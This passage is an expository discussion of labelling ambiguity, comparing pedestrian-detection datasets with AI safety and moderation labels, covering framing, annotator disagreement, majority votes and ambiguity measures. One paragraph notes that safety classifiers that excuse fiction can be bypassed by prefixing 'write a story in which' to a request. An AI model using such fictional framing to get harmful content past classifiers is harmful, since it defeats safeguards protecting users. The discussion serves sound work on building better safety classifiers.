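Both kinds of mistake still occur. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) describe harmful requests wrapped in stories or role-play, and harmless prompts that classifiers flag for their vocabulary. Their remedy, which resembles the change of prompt for GPT-4, is to have the classifier write down what the user is trying to achieve before giving the label. The version they rewarded for describing the user's goal faithfully had the best average score across five benchmarks.

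Even a better reader may be unable to classify a quotation if the policy doesn't specify how to treat it. For example, Berlin and Swanda's rule about slurs conflicted with their exclusion for educational material.

People have the same trouble, as shown by a case before the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about what to remove. In 2020 a user posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man can't choose between two buttons. A Turkish flag covered the man's face. One button was labelled with the claim that the Armenian genocide is a lie, and the other with the claim that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it.

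Facebook removed the post as hate speech. It allowed people to share hateful statements to condemn them, but argued that this user hadn't made that intention clear. In May 2021 the board overturned the decision. The majority read the cartoon as satire of a government that both denies an atrocity and justifies it, since the joke depends on the two claims being incompatible. A minority thought the user's purpose wasn't clear enough.

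The post contained no quotation marks or words of disapproval. Readers could recognise the criticism only if they knew the cartoon and something about Turkish politics. Facebook's moderators could also make an exception for satire, but the company had left this out of its public policy, so the user couldn't have known to rely on it. The board told Facebook to publish the exception.

### Instructions that work inside a story

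A mannequin's surroundings, such as a window display and a price tag, help show that it isn't a person. Similarly, the words around a quoted insult help show that the writer isn't insulting anyone. This suggests that a safety classifier should take into account the frame, meaning whatever surrounds a passage and affects how people take it, except in the harm categories where the frame makes no difference.

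The sentence "they are all vermin", written about a religious group, is an attack under Meta's policy when it stands alone. The message "My neighbour said they are all vermin, and I asked him to leave" contains the same words, but its writer is reporting the attack and objecting to it. Hate speech is something a speaker does with words, so quoting the sentence in this way changes its class.

Suppose a chemist in a thriller teaches her apprentice to make a poisonous gas, and the dialogue gives the correct ingredients, quantities, temperatures and order of steps. A reader could follow these instructions even though the chemist is fictional and the author may be horrified by chemical weapons. The instructions would work equally well in quotation marks or under a heading that condemns them.

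The author could take the scene out of the category by changing what the chemist tells her apprentice. If the chemist mentions a locked cabinet, a bad smell and a long night's work but no ingredients, readers learn nothing they could use. A policy for this category should therefore allow thrillers about poison gas and treat their technical detail the same way it would outside fiction.

This suggests a simple test for a policy writer, which is to compare the harm a reader could do with the passage in its frame and with the passage alone. The frame should change the label if the harm appears only when the frame is removed, but not if the harm is the same either way.

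Some other categories are easy to sort this way:

- A threat works like hate speech. A woman who tells the police that a man has threatened to kill her, and repeats his words, isn't threatening anyone.
- A private home address works like the weapon instructions. If someone posts a screenshot to complain that a stranger has published a singer's address, the complaint publishes it again.
- Harassment can go either way. A single post that quotes an insult to criticise it isn't harassment, but a hundred people who quote the insult to its target every morning are harassing her.

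The test doesn't settle every case. A slur can hurt a reader even when the writer condemns it, so a platform for children might remove mentions as well as uses. Companies also generally prohibit sexual content about children, including in fiction. Both rules define the category by what appears in the text, regardless of who is speaking or why. A policy should be explicit about this, because a classifier that has learned to excuse quotations in one category may excuse them in another.

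A novelist and a poisoner can send the same request. If intent and content have separate labels, a company can block the answer without labeling the novelist's intent as harmful.

A detector that has learned to ignore everything in a shop window will miss a person arranging the display, just as a classifier that has learned to ignore everything in a story will miss working instructions. Both systems treat the setting as proof that its contents are harmless or unreal. The person in the window isn't trying to fool the detector, but anyone can deliberately exploit the classifier's error by typing "write a story in which" before a request.

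### Labelling the frame separately

A labelling team can record what an object is and whether it is real as separate facts. *Towards Reflected Object Detection* (2024) describes a benchmark of household objects, such as cups, chairs and bananas, in which labellers gave each object a category, a bounding box and a label for whether it was real or a reflection. A chair in a mirror is still labelled "chair", and an engineer can keep or discard the reflections later.

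The same method would suit people in driving data. Labellers could mark each human figure and add "live", "mannequin", "picture", "reflection" or "test dummy". Engineers working on emergency braking could then include the dummies, while those counting pedestrians could leave them out. This would take longer than leaving posters unlabelled, and a billboard of a football crowd might need hundreds of boxes, so a team would probably want a single box for each picture of a crowd.

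A policy team could do something similar with text. A labeller would record that the message about the bus contains a slur and that the writer condemns it. For the thriller, she would record that it contains working instructions and that a fictional character gives them. The platform's hate speech rule would use both facts, while its weapons rule would use only the first. If the company later decided to allow satire, it could look for the posts already marked as satirical instead of labelling them all again. Labellers would still have to judge the writer's attitude, and the board's split over the cartoon suggests that they wouldn't always agree.

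Perception teams could also adapt the paired-text method that Gligorić and colleagues used. A team could photograph a person on a pavement and a mannequin in the same coat at the same spot, then photograph both behind a shop window. A detector that relied on the window would label both as people on the pavement and both as mannequins behind the glass. The team could then find the error before a car encountered a real person working in a shop window.

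For some purposes, such as privacy, the frame makes no difference in driving data either. Peng and colleagues require all human faces to be blurred before labellers receive the images. The braking system should ignore a passer-by's reflection in a shop window, because the reflection isn't a pedestrian, but her face must still be blurred if it is recognisable.

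## Why labellers disagree

Oversight Board members split over the cartoon although they had all seen the same image and had time to argue about it. Most labellers get a few seconds per example and never meet, and they often disagree. A team that wants to reduce disagreement has to find out what causes it, because sharper photographs won't help if the rule is badly worded.

### Two lists of causes

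Schwirten and colleagues trace ambiguous labels in driving data to the image and the labelling guide. The image may show a pedestrian who is distant, blurred, badly lit or half hidden by a van. The guide may leave unclear which of two neighbouring classes a person belongs to, such as whether a stopped cyclist is a "pedestrian" or a "rider". Later work on detection datasets reports similar causes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) lists distance, poor lighting and crowds as common reasons for disagreement about pedestrians. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that labellers disagreed about background objects that were hard to make out and about related classes such as "car" and "van".

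For safety labels, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, name three sources:

- Operational failure: the labeller misunderstands the task or makes a mistake in doing it.
- Policy ambiguity: the wording allows more than one reading. A ban on "offensive language", for example, may not specify whether a teacher can quote some.
- Value pluralism: labellers hold different views of what is harmful.

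Each source of disagreement needs its own remedy. Better training and checks reduce operational failures, and rewording the policy reduces ambiguity. Pluralism requires a discussion about whose views the policy should follow.

The two lists overlap only in part.

| Cause | Driving data | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A parked car hides the cyclist's feet | The labeller sees one message but not the quarrel before it |
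| Mistakes | A tired labeller marks a van as a car | A labeller judges the user's question instead of the chatbot's reply |
| Unclear definition | The guide doesn't cover a cyclist who has stopped | The policy doesn't cover quotation |
| Different values | No clear counterpart | One labeller finds a joke about a religion hateful and another finds it harmless |

Perception labellers also make mistakes, although Schwirten and colleagues treat these separately from ambiguity. The car industry experts interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues blamed wrong class labels partly on tiredness. Oesterling and colleagues' list does not include missing information, though it is common in moderation. A labeller can see that a photograph is blurred, but may not notice that a message taken out of its conversation is missing context, because the message can look complete.

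Cases of value pluralism are hard to find in driving data. Labellers may disagree about whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian, but few would think the other answer wronged anybody. The nearest case is perhaps that of wheelchair users, whom Cityscapes classes as riders. They might well object if a car braked later for riders than for pedestrians, but engineers could address that by changing the braking without changing the label.

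Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and pluralism is blurry. They give the example of a rule that a chatbot should encourage "a sense of brotherhood". Anyone trying to clarify the rule would have to choose between different people's ideas of brotherhood.

### A small model of each labeller

A team could ask labellers to explain each decision, but this takes time, and people often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each labeller's rules from the labels alone:

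1. GPT-4o reads the texts in BeaverTails, a public collection of chatbot exchanges with safety labels, and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety.
2. Software removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, and GPT-4o names each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves a vocabulary of 483 concepts.
3. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, marks the concepts present in each text, about ten on average.
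4. A simple model learns which concepts go with one labeller's "unsafe" labels. Every labeller gets a separate model.

The concepts record what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful. Two labellers' models therefore take the same facts as input and differ only in how they use them.

One version of the model gives each concept a weight and estimates the probability of an "unsafe" label as σ(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃), where each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The other version learns a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and labels a text unsafe if it matches any rule.

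Both versions treat a text as "safe until proven unsafe". No weight can be negative, so a concept can only count towards "unsafe" or have no effect. This stops the model from learning that a text is safe because it mentions food. It also makes exceptions awkward, because the model can't learn that condemnation excuses a slur and would instead need a rule that combines the slur with some sign of hostility.

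In a test of the method, GPT-4o labelled texts once as "Alice", with instructions to treat weapons as safe, and once as "Bob", with instructions to treat drugs as safe. The concepts found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons.

Five language models then labelled the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, as well as a second public collection, WildGuardMix. Any two of the models disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails texts. The table shows how well the learned rules reproduced each set of labels.

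| Source of the labels | BeaverTails: accuracy | BeaverTails: "unsafe" labels found | WildGuardMix: accuracy | WildGuardMix: "unsafe" labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| The dataset's own labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

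The vocabulary came from BeaverTails but worked fairly well on WildGuardMix, so it isn't tied to one dataset. But accuracy overstates how well the rules work, because a model that defaults to "safe" is right about most safe texts without learning anything. The rules found fewer than half of the BeaverTails texts that Qwen3-4B had labelled unsafe. A rule's presence in a labeller's model is therefore some evidence of how that labeller decides, but its absence is much weaker evidence.

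### Where raters departed from the experts

Oesterling and colleagues next applied the method to people. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had collected 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. 123 American raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation on 16 questions, and a single "yes" made it unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters from their analysis for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

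Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of all cases. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30% of all cases, and the reverse happened in 4%.

Oesterling and colleagues modelled each rater individually and the experts as a group, then looked for rules that only the rater used. Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. This was an operational failure, since the task was to judge the reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these objections to policy ambiguity, because the instructions didn't make clear whether such replies were good enough.

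Labels also differed between demographic groups. The model of the millennials' majority label had a rule that the model for older raters lacked. The rule combined false claims, a kind reply and a change of subject. It matched a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

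Oesterling and colleagues present this difference between the age groups as value pluralism. But when individual raters objected to the same behaviour, changing the subject, the researchers attributed the objections to policy ambiguity. An instruction about changing the subject might have removed the difference between the age groups, or the groups might still have disagreed about what chatbots owe to people with false beliefs. The labels fit either explanation, and the researchers concede that their method shows what labellers disagree about but not why.

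The comparison with the experts also explains only part of the disagreement. It tests for extra reasons raters might have to call a reply unsafe, so it doesn't explain the far more common case in which the experts objected and most raters didn't.

A labeller's background doesn't predict much either. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limited these figures, since most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a company that recruits a balanced mix of ages and ethnic groups can't assume it has captured the range of views.

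### Giving every labeller perfect information

A thought experiment separates the causes of disagreement more clearly. Suppose everyone who labels driving data has clear video of each road user from every side, and everyone who labels messages knows the full history of the speaker and the people addressed.

Many disagreements about driving data can be resolved. Some end when a clearer view shows whether a dark shape in the fog is a person or a signpost, or reveals a cyclist's hidden foot. Others arise when the labelling guide doesn't cover a case, such as a woman astride her bicycle, and adding a sentence to the guide settles them. A labeller who would have preferred "rider" can then write "pedestrian" without feeling that she has done anything wrong.

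Some disagreements about messages would disappear too. Labellers would know whether "I know where you live" was a joke or a threat. The cartoonist's other posts might show that he campaigns for recognition of the Armenian genocide.

Some disagreements would probably persist even if labellers saw the full conversation. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) shows two people discussing the comment "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." The full history might reveal that the recipient had asked ten such questions that day. Some readers would still find the reply demeaning, and others would find it deserved.

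Chen and Zhang ran a small version of this experiment with 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Each rater marked the range of toxicity scores that seemed acceptable, rather than a single score. A wide range meant the rater was unsure, and little overlap between ranges meant raters disagreed. When raters could also see the comment being answered, their ranges for the most ambiguous tenth of comments narrowed by 25.7%. Average disagreement across all 50 comments rose by 3.54%, though the increase wasn't statistically significant by the study's standard.

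Individual labellers became more certain, but they did not agree with each other any more than before. Chen and Zhang suggest that the context may have exposed new disagreements about what "toxic" means. The evidence is thin, because a tenth of 50 comments is only five, and one earlier comment gives much less context than a full history.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) gave labellers more context by showing them each Reddit comment within its thread. Three people labelled every comment in each of six languages. Their average kappa (agreement beyond chance) on whether a comment might be toxic was only 0.42.

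The English labellers then reviewed 47 comments that they all considered implicitly toxic and sorted their remaining disagreements. All three had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on whether the question was whom a comment targeted or something else about it. Some differences were slips, and others were compatible answers, as when one labeller recorded a comment's remark about President Erdogan and another recorded its remark about Muslim Turks. Once they allowed for both, agreement reached at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining differences to different readings that they all considered valid.

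Both fields therefore have disagreements about the definition that more information can't resolve. In driving data, almost any sensible ruling on the stopped cyclist works if everyone follows it. A ruling on the Wikipedia comment would also make the labels match, but a labeller could apply it correctly and still think it wrong. Value pluralism is this remaining disagreement about what the rule should be.

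A team can look for disagreement with the policy itself by first ruling out the other causes. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each example. If two labellers cite different guidelines for the same message, the policy probably needs an order of precedence. If they cite the same guideline but choose different labels, one of them may have made a mistake, or the guideline's wording may be unclear. If a labeller applies the guideline correctly but objects to the result, they disagree with the policy, and retraining the labeller won't resolve that.

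### Agreement by type of harm

If disagreement about values matters most where harm is least tangible, agreement should vary by type of harm. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested this with 525 chatbot replies to prompts about disability. Two of four raters, all with personal experience of disability, labelled each reply as harmful or safe. The two raters disagreed on 143 replies (27.2%), and kappa averaged 0.31.

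Labellers agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. They agreed less on erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant (kappa 0.18), and on pity (kappa 0.09, barely better than chance). One example of physical harm is telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Labellers can recognise that danger whatever they believe about disability. Pity is harder to agree on because a remark about how brave a wheelchair user is to go to work may please one reader and insult another.

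Kim and colleagues argue that vague guidelines did not cause the disagreement, because the same guidelines produced agreement on the clear cases. This doesn't quite follow, since a document can define physical harm precisely and pity loosely. Disagreement that persisted under a 300-line definition of pity would be stronger evidence. The sample is also small, with only 11 prompts about pity and 33 replies to them from the three chatbots tested. The ranking of categories by disagreement also depends on the measure used. Raters disputed the largest share of replies, a third, in the categories for denial of human rights and advice about identity.

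Li and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern. People in their study rated prompts as more harmful when the danger was immediate and tangible, and disagreed most about prompts in the middle to upper part of the harm scale. They disagreed, for example, about a question on which objects academic papers mention most often in cases of self-harm.

Some of this disagreement is about where harm begins. The four raters in *DisaBench* ranked the categories in almost the same order when they scored the prompts themselves from 1 to 5, but their median scores ranged from 2 to 4. Raters with such different medians would often give opposite answers if asked only whether a prompt was harmful, even when they agreed on which of two prompts was more harmful.

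### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

The instructions also determine how much of this disagreement appears in the labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own view, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a written rule. In its experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

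| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving labellers the short definition worked no better than giving them none. Those who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinion, probably because they filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement from the labels, though nothing suggests that they changed anyone's mind about hate speech.

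Asking labellers for their own views works like a survey, so a platform can learn which posts divide its users and which almost everyone condemns. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people everywhere judged support for mass murder to be very harmful but differed widely over sexually explicit language. However, a good survey needs many respondents. Another study they cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. And because no answer counts as wrong, it is hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless label.

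The argument for a rule is that a platform has to apply one policy to everybody. Disagreement then means that a labeller has misapplied the guide or that the guide is inadequate, and the team can find out which. People can also criticise a written rule, whereas nobody can inspect the private standards of 20 labellers. The drawback is that someone has to choose whose belief the rule expresses, and the people it affects most may have no say.

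Röttger and colleagues consider both methods legitimate if the team chooses one deliberately. They criticize datasets that use neither, where labellers rely on their own views and the team treats the result as a consistent standard. Perception teams seldom face this choice, because they rarely need to know how opinions differ on whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian.

### What a majority vote removes

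Teams often combine several labels by taking the majority. If each labeller independently has a 30% chance of mistaking a distant pedestrian for a signpost, a majority of three will be wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or about 22%. With 25 labellers, this falls below 2%.

Now suppose that 30% of the population finds a certain phrase hateful, and the team picks labellers at random. By the same arithmetic, a majority of three labellers will flag the phrase about 22% of the time, and a majority of 25 will flag it less than 2% of the time. Hiring more labellers removes the minority's view of the phrase just as effectively as it removes errors about the pedestrian. If that 30% includes most of the people whom the phrase describes, the other labellers will usually outvote those who may understand it best.

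*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that averaging labels presents a value judgement as a fact, and suggests that safety classifiers may have the same problem. Its evidence comes from one dataset, HateXplain, in which three people labelled each post and sometimes disagreed over whether it was hateful or merely offensive. With only three labellers, a 2–1 split could also mean that one of them misread the post.

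Adding another rater doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *DisaBench*, a fifth rater settled the 143 disputes, marking 57 replies as harmful and 86 as safe. This rater was an expert in testing AI systems but had no experience of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category.

Teams can instead keep the individual labels, as *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that learns to predict each labeller's answer separately, so its output shows how divided they would be. A platform still has to decide whether to remove the post, but it can see that the decision is contested.

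Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to a model of the majority, so that it flags whatever any of the groups considers harmful. The added rules can only make a text unsafe, so the combined model still flags everything the majority's model does. This helps a group that wants more protection but not one whose members already have too many posts removed. Röttger and colleagues cite research showing that labellers who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Black users whose ordinary speech is flagged would need the platform to remove a rule, which this proposal doesn't allow.

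## Recording cases that have no settled answer

A dataset needs some entry for each example its labellers disagree about, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Suppose ten people look at a dim figure beside a hedge and judge whether it is a human being. Six say yes, two say no and two say they can't tell. The dataset's team can record this in six main ways.

| Entry for the dim figure | Effect in training | Effect in scoring |
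|---|---|---|
| Forced label, "person" | The detector learns from it as a certain case | A detector that reports nobody has missed a person |
| Ignore region | The figure counts neither as a person nor as background | Neither answer changes the score |
| "Unsure" | The team needs a further rule, such as leaving the figure out | The same |
| Middle class, such as "possible person" | The detector learns a third answer | Only the third answer is right, unless the team merges it with another |
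| All ten votes | The detector learns to predict the split | The team compares the predicted split with the real one |
| Several accepted answers | The detector learns from the accepted answer closest to its own | "Person" and "nobody" are both right |

### Forced labels and ignore regions

Teams sometimes force a label on purpose. Carion and colleagues normally let the people who label SAM 3's test images mark a phrase as ambiguous. But they removed this option when they rechecked phrases that were supposed to be absent from an image, using about a thousand image-phrase pairs in each of seven subject areas. The labellers had to choose between present and absent, which kept ambiguous data out of the estimate of human performance. The drawback is that the labels don't show who was unsure. If ten people who can't tell whether the figure is human have to guess, they may well split 5–5, which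 will look like a firm disagreement.

Pedestrian benchmarks rely heavily on ignore regions. Labellers for *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* drew one around any figure smaller than 20 pixels, any figure whose class they doubted, and any group they couldn't separate into individuals. The daytime images have about 41 ignore regions for every 100 labelled pedestrians, and the night images have about 57, probably because darkness and motion blur make figures harder to identify.

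In scoring, a detection that falls mostly inside an ignore region doesn't count as a false positive. The usual measure of overlap divides the area two boxes share by the area they cover together. This fails for a large region, because a box of 200 pixels inside a region of 10,000 pixels has an overlap of only 0.02. *The 1st Tiny Object Detection Challenge* (2020), which describes a contest to find people only a few pixels high, therefore divides by the area of the detection alone, giving an overlap of 1. The contest's labellers also had a separate label for "uncertain" people. These people were scored exactly like ignore regions, but anyone who wants to treat them differently can still find them in the data.

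Ignore regions need special handling in training too. A detector learns what isn't a person from patches of background, so a patch taken from an ignore region may train it to treat a real person as background. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, trained a model to rescore the boxes that a detector proposes. They counted a box that matched a labelled person as a positive example, even inside an ignore region, and left out any other box with at least half its area in such a region.

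Benchmarks also ignore some clear cases. *WiderPerson* (2019) ignores riders, crowds and partly visible people when it scores pedestrian detectors. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* ignores riders by default, so if its labellers classed the woman astride her bicycle as a rider, a detector that reports her as a pedestrian is not penalised. This default is sensible because most cars don't need to distinguish riders from pedestrians, and the benchmark can enforce the distinction for those that do.

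### A middle class for harm

Researchers who build safety datasets have less reason to ignore doubtful cases, because they often want to study them. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested safety classifiers on the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. For one part of the benchmark, they listed things that people in each country should not do and used a language model to write requests for content about doing them. Four labellers then judged each request and a chatbot's reply, and they disagreed more than they did on generic topics. For example, they disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe, although only insulting the family is illegal.

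Tasawong and colleagues therefore added a "sensitive" class for text that might upset a group without harming anyone, such as a letter to the king of Thailand that criticises the government. They also gave this label to any example on which the labellers reached no clear majority. As a result, a request gets the same label whether four labellers all consider it sensitive or split evenly between "safe" and "harmful".

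The main scoring then drops this class, because existing classifiers output only "safe" or "harmful". Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive requests as safe, since a chatbot can still answer them with care, and sensitive replies as harmful, to be cautious. On English requests, the classifiers scored about 43 points lower on average on the part of the benchmark that includes sensitive requests than on clear-cut requests about local culture. Some of this gap probably comes from counting sensitive requests as safe, because the measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on how common harmful examples are. Only 22% of the requests in the part with sensitive requests count as harmful, compared with 50% of the clear-cut ones, so a classifier that guessed at random would score about 22 on the first and 50 on the second.

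Tasawong and colleagues also report results without the sensitive cases, as a pedestrian-detection benchmark would, but they give those results little weight because sensitive cases are the main difficulty in cultural safety. They had expected classifiers to give sensitive text middling scores, but the three they examined mostly gave it scores near 0 or 1. A company therefore can't find its doubtful messages just by looking for scores near 0.5.

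Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen Team, can give a third answer itself. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement between applications. Few training examples had this label at first, so the Qwen Team generated more:

1. They divided the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, they trained models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one tended to flag borderline messages and another tended to let them pass.
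3. They ran these models on the other half and labelled a message "controversial" where the models conflicted.
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The label therefore marks messages close to the models' own boundary, and these needn't be the messages that divide people.

A company that uses Qwen3Guard can treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores for one version of the classifier on three collections of user messages.

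| Test set | Trained with two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

Aegis has a strict policy and the other two are more permissive, so using the mode that suits the policy adds 5 to 10 points. Using the wrong mode gives worse results than having no middle class. The Qwen Team's headline averages use the better mode for each test set, which slightly overstates the classifier's performance, although a company could choose a mode by trying both on a few hundred of its own labelled messages.

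Adding a middle class between "safe" and "harmful" also gives labellers two boundaries to disagree about instead of one. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, labellers agreed much less on the middle class, "sensitive", than on "safe" or "harmful".

### Keeping the votes, or accepting more than one answer

Storing the labellers' votes avoids drawing another boundary. If the votes on a dim figure split 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a detector can train on those shares instead of treating the label "person" as certain. A common training penalty is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the share of labellers who gave each answer and q is the share the model predicts. The penalty is smallest when q matches p for every answer, so the model does best by predicting how the labellers split.

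*No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) describes a model that plausibly predicted which pictures of pedestrians would divide people, though it slightly overestimated how much. A model trained on single labels couldn't do this. An earlier study of crowdsourced labels, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), found that quality scores that accounted for disagreement gave better ground truth than a majority vote in every task tested. The main cost of recording disagreement is paying for many labels per example. With three labellers, the share who say yes can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

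Carion and colleagues accepted several answers for the same image and phrase. In one part of SAM 3's benchmark, three people separately outlined everything in an image that matched a phrase. They sometimes disagreed about where an object ended, how many objects there were, or whether a vehicle was a Jeep. The researchers compared SAM 3's outlines with each of the three versions and kept the best score.

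Scoring against the closest of three people's answers, instead of a single person's, makes a large difference even when people are compared with each other. When Carion and colleagues scored one person's outlines against another's, a randomly chosen pair scored 55.5 out of 100 and the best-matching pair for each phrase scored 76.2. A model scored against a single person would therefore lose many points for answers that somebody else had also given. The drawback is that the closest answer may come from a careless labeller, and the model gets full credit for matching it.

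*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) suggests accepting an extra answer only if it follows from a valid reading of the policy. It lists 18 problems in the airline and retail policies used to test AI agents. In 17, the official answer followed only one of several valid readings, so an agent could lose marks for following another. The remedy in these cases is to tighten the policy or accept all the valid answers. In the remaining case, the official answer was wrong because it broke the policy on any reading.

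The method is of little use when there are only two possible labels. If a test accepts both "hateful" and "not hateful" for a disputed post, every classifier gets it right, so the post doesn't help the team compare them. It is more useful for questions with many possible answers, such as which rule a post breaks.

### One number for ambiguity

A team that keeps the votes may want to rank its examples by how doubtful they are. Schwirten and colleagues use a measure that runs from 0, when everyone gives the same definite answer, to 1. Let n be the number of labellers, of whom n_yes say yes, n_no say no and n_? can't tell. The ambiguity α is

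α = 1 − γ · 2 |n_yes / (n − n_?) − 1/2|, where γ = 1 − n_? / n.

If nobody gives a definite answer, the fraction has no value and α is set to 1.

For the dim figure, γ = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and six of the eight definite answers are yes, a share of 0.75. So α = 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.6. The formula simplifies to

α = 1 − |n_yes − n_no| / n,

so it depends only on how far one answer leads the other. The dim figure has a lead of four votes out of ten, which again gives 0.6. Seven yes and three no would also give 0.6, as would four yes and six unsure.

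α reaches its maximum of 1 both when five people firmly vote yes and five firmly vote no, and when all ten can't tell. Losing this distinction often does little harm in driving data, because both results usually mean that the image is hard to read. A 5–5 split could also come from a gap in the labelling guide, but a ruling would normally close that gap.

With harm labels, the two results call for different responses. If ten people can't tell whether "I know where you live" is a threat, they probably need to see the rest of the conversation. If five people find a joke about a religion hateful and five don't, they may disagree about the policy itself, which more context wouldn't settle. A team that sees only α = 1 might spend money retrieving old conversations when it needed to decide on policy, or rewrite a policy that was already clear.

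Recording both the share of labellers who can't tell and the ambiguity among the rest would preserve the difference. For the joke, the share would be 0 and the ambiguity 1. For the possible threat, the share would be 1 and the ambiguity would be undefined, because nobody gave a definite answer. The team would still have to ask the labellers why they were unsure, since some may have the whole conversation but not understand the policy.

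### Removing the doubtful pedestrians

Schwirten and colleagues used the measure to test whether a detector learns better without its most doubtful examples. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* gives only a final label for each figure, so they used the model from *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* to estimate how labellers would have voted on whether each figure was human. They trained one detector on all the data and another on the data without figures that had an ambiguity of 0.65 or more. With ten labellers, this cutoff would remove any figure on which one answer led by three votes or fewer, so the dim figure would stay in.

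The detector trained on the smaller set had better precision and F1 but slightly lower recall. It did better overall on every group of pedestrians in the benchmark except the one that includes heavily occluded people (those with much of their body hidden). Occluded figures are more likely to be ambiguous, so removing ambiguous figures from the training set had removed a disproportionate number of occluded ones. Removing ambiguous figures from the test set as well improved every score for both detectors, but only because it made the test easier.

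An experiment in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* gives an idea of how large such a loss can be. It compared two versions of a detector that differed only in whether their training data included people who were between 40% and 80% hidden. The table gives the miss rate (lower is better), averaged over several levels of false positives.

| People in the training data | Miss rate, people less than 40% hidden | Miss rate, people 40–80% hidden |
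|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% hidden | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Up to 80% hidden | 8.1% | 33.9% |

Leaving out the hidden people gained less than one point on the easy cases and lost 18 points on the hard ones, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars.

Results can also depend on how the training software treats the part of the picture where a removed figure stood. If it treats that area as background, the detector is trained to report nobody there and becomes less likely to report people who are hard to see, which alone could raise precision and lower recall. In the experiment on hidden people, the software avoided this problem by treating the removed figures as ignore regions. Schwirten and colleagues don't say how they handled theirs, so their result may partly come from treating those areas as background.

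### Removing the doubtful messages

In a harm dataset, the same pruning would probably most affect messages whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Labellers are likely to split over a slur that members of a group use among themselves, a phrase that is ordinary in one dialect and rude in another, or an insult that only a minority of them recognise.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 posts with a certain slur. In 900 of them the slur is an attack, and nearly every labeller flags it. In the other 100, people use it as a name for themselves, and the labellers split evenly. If the team prunes the posts that labellers disagree on, it removes those 100, and every remaining post with the slur is hateful. A classifier trained on these posts has no examples of the exception and will probably flag people who have reclaimed the word. If the team prunes the test set too, the classifier's score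 may well rise despite this error.

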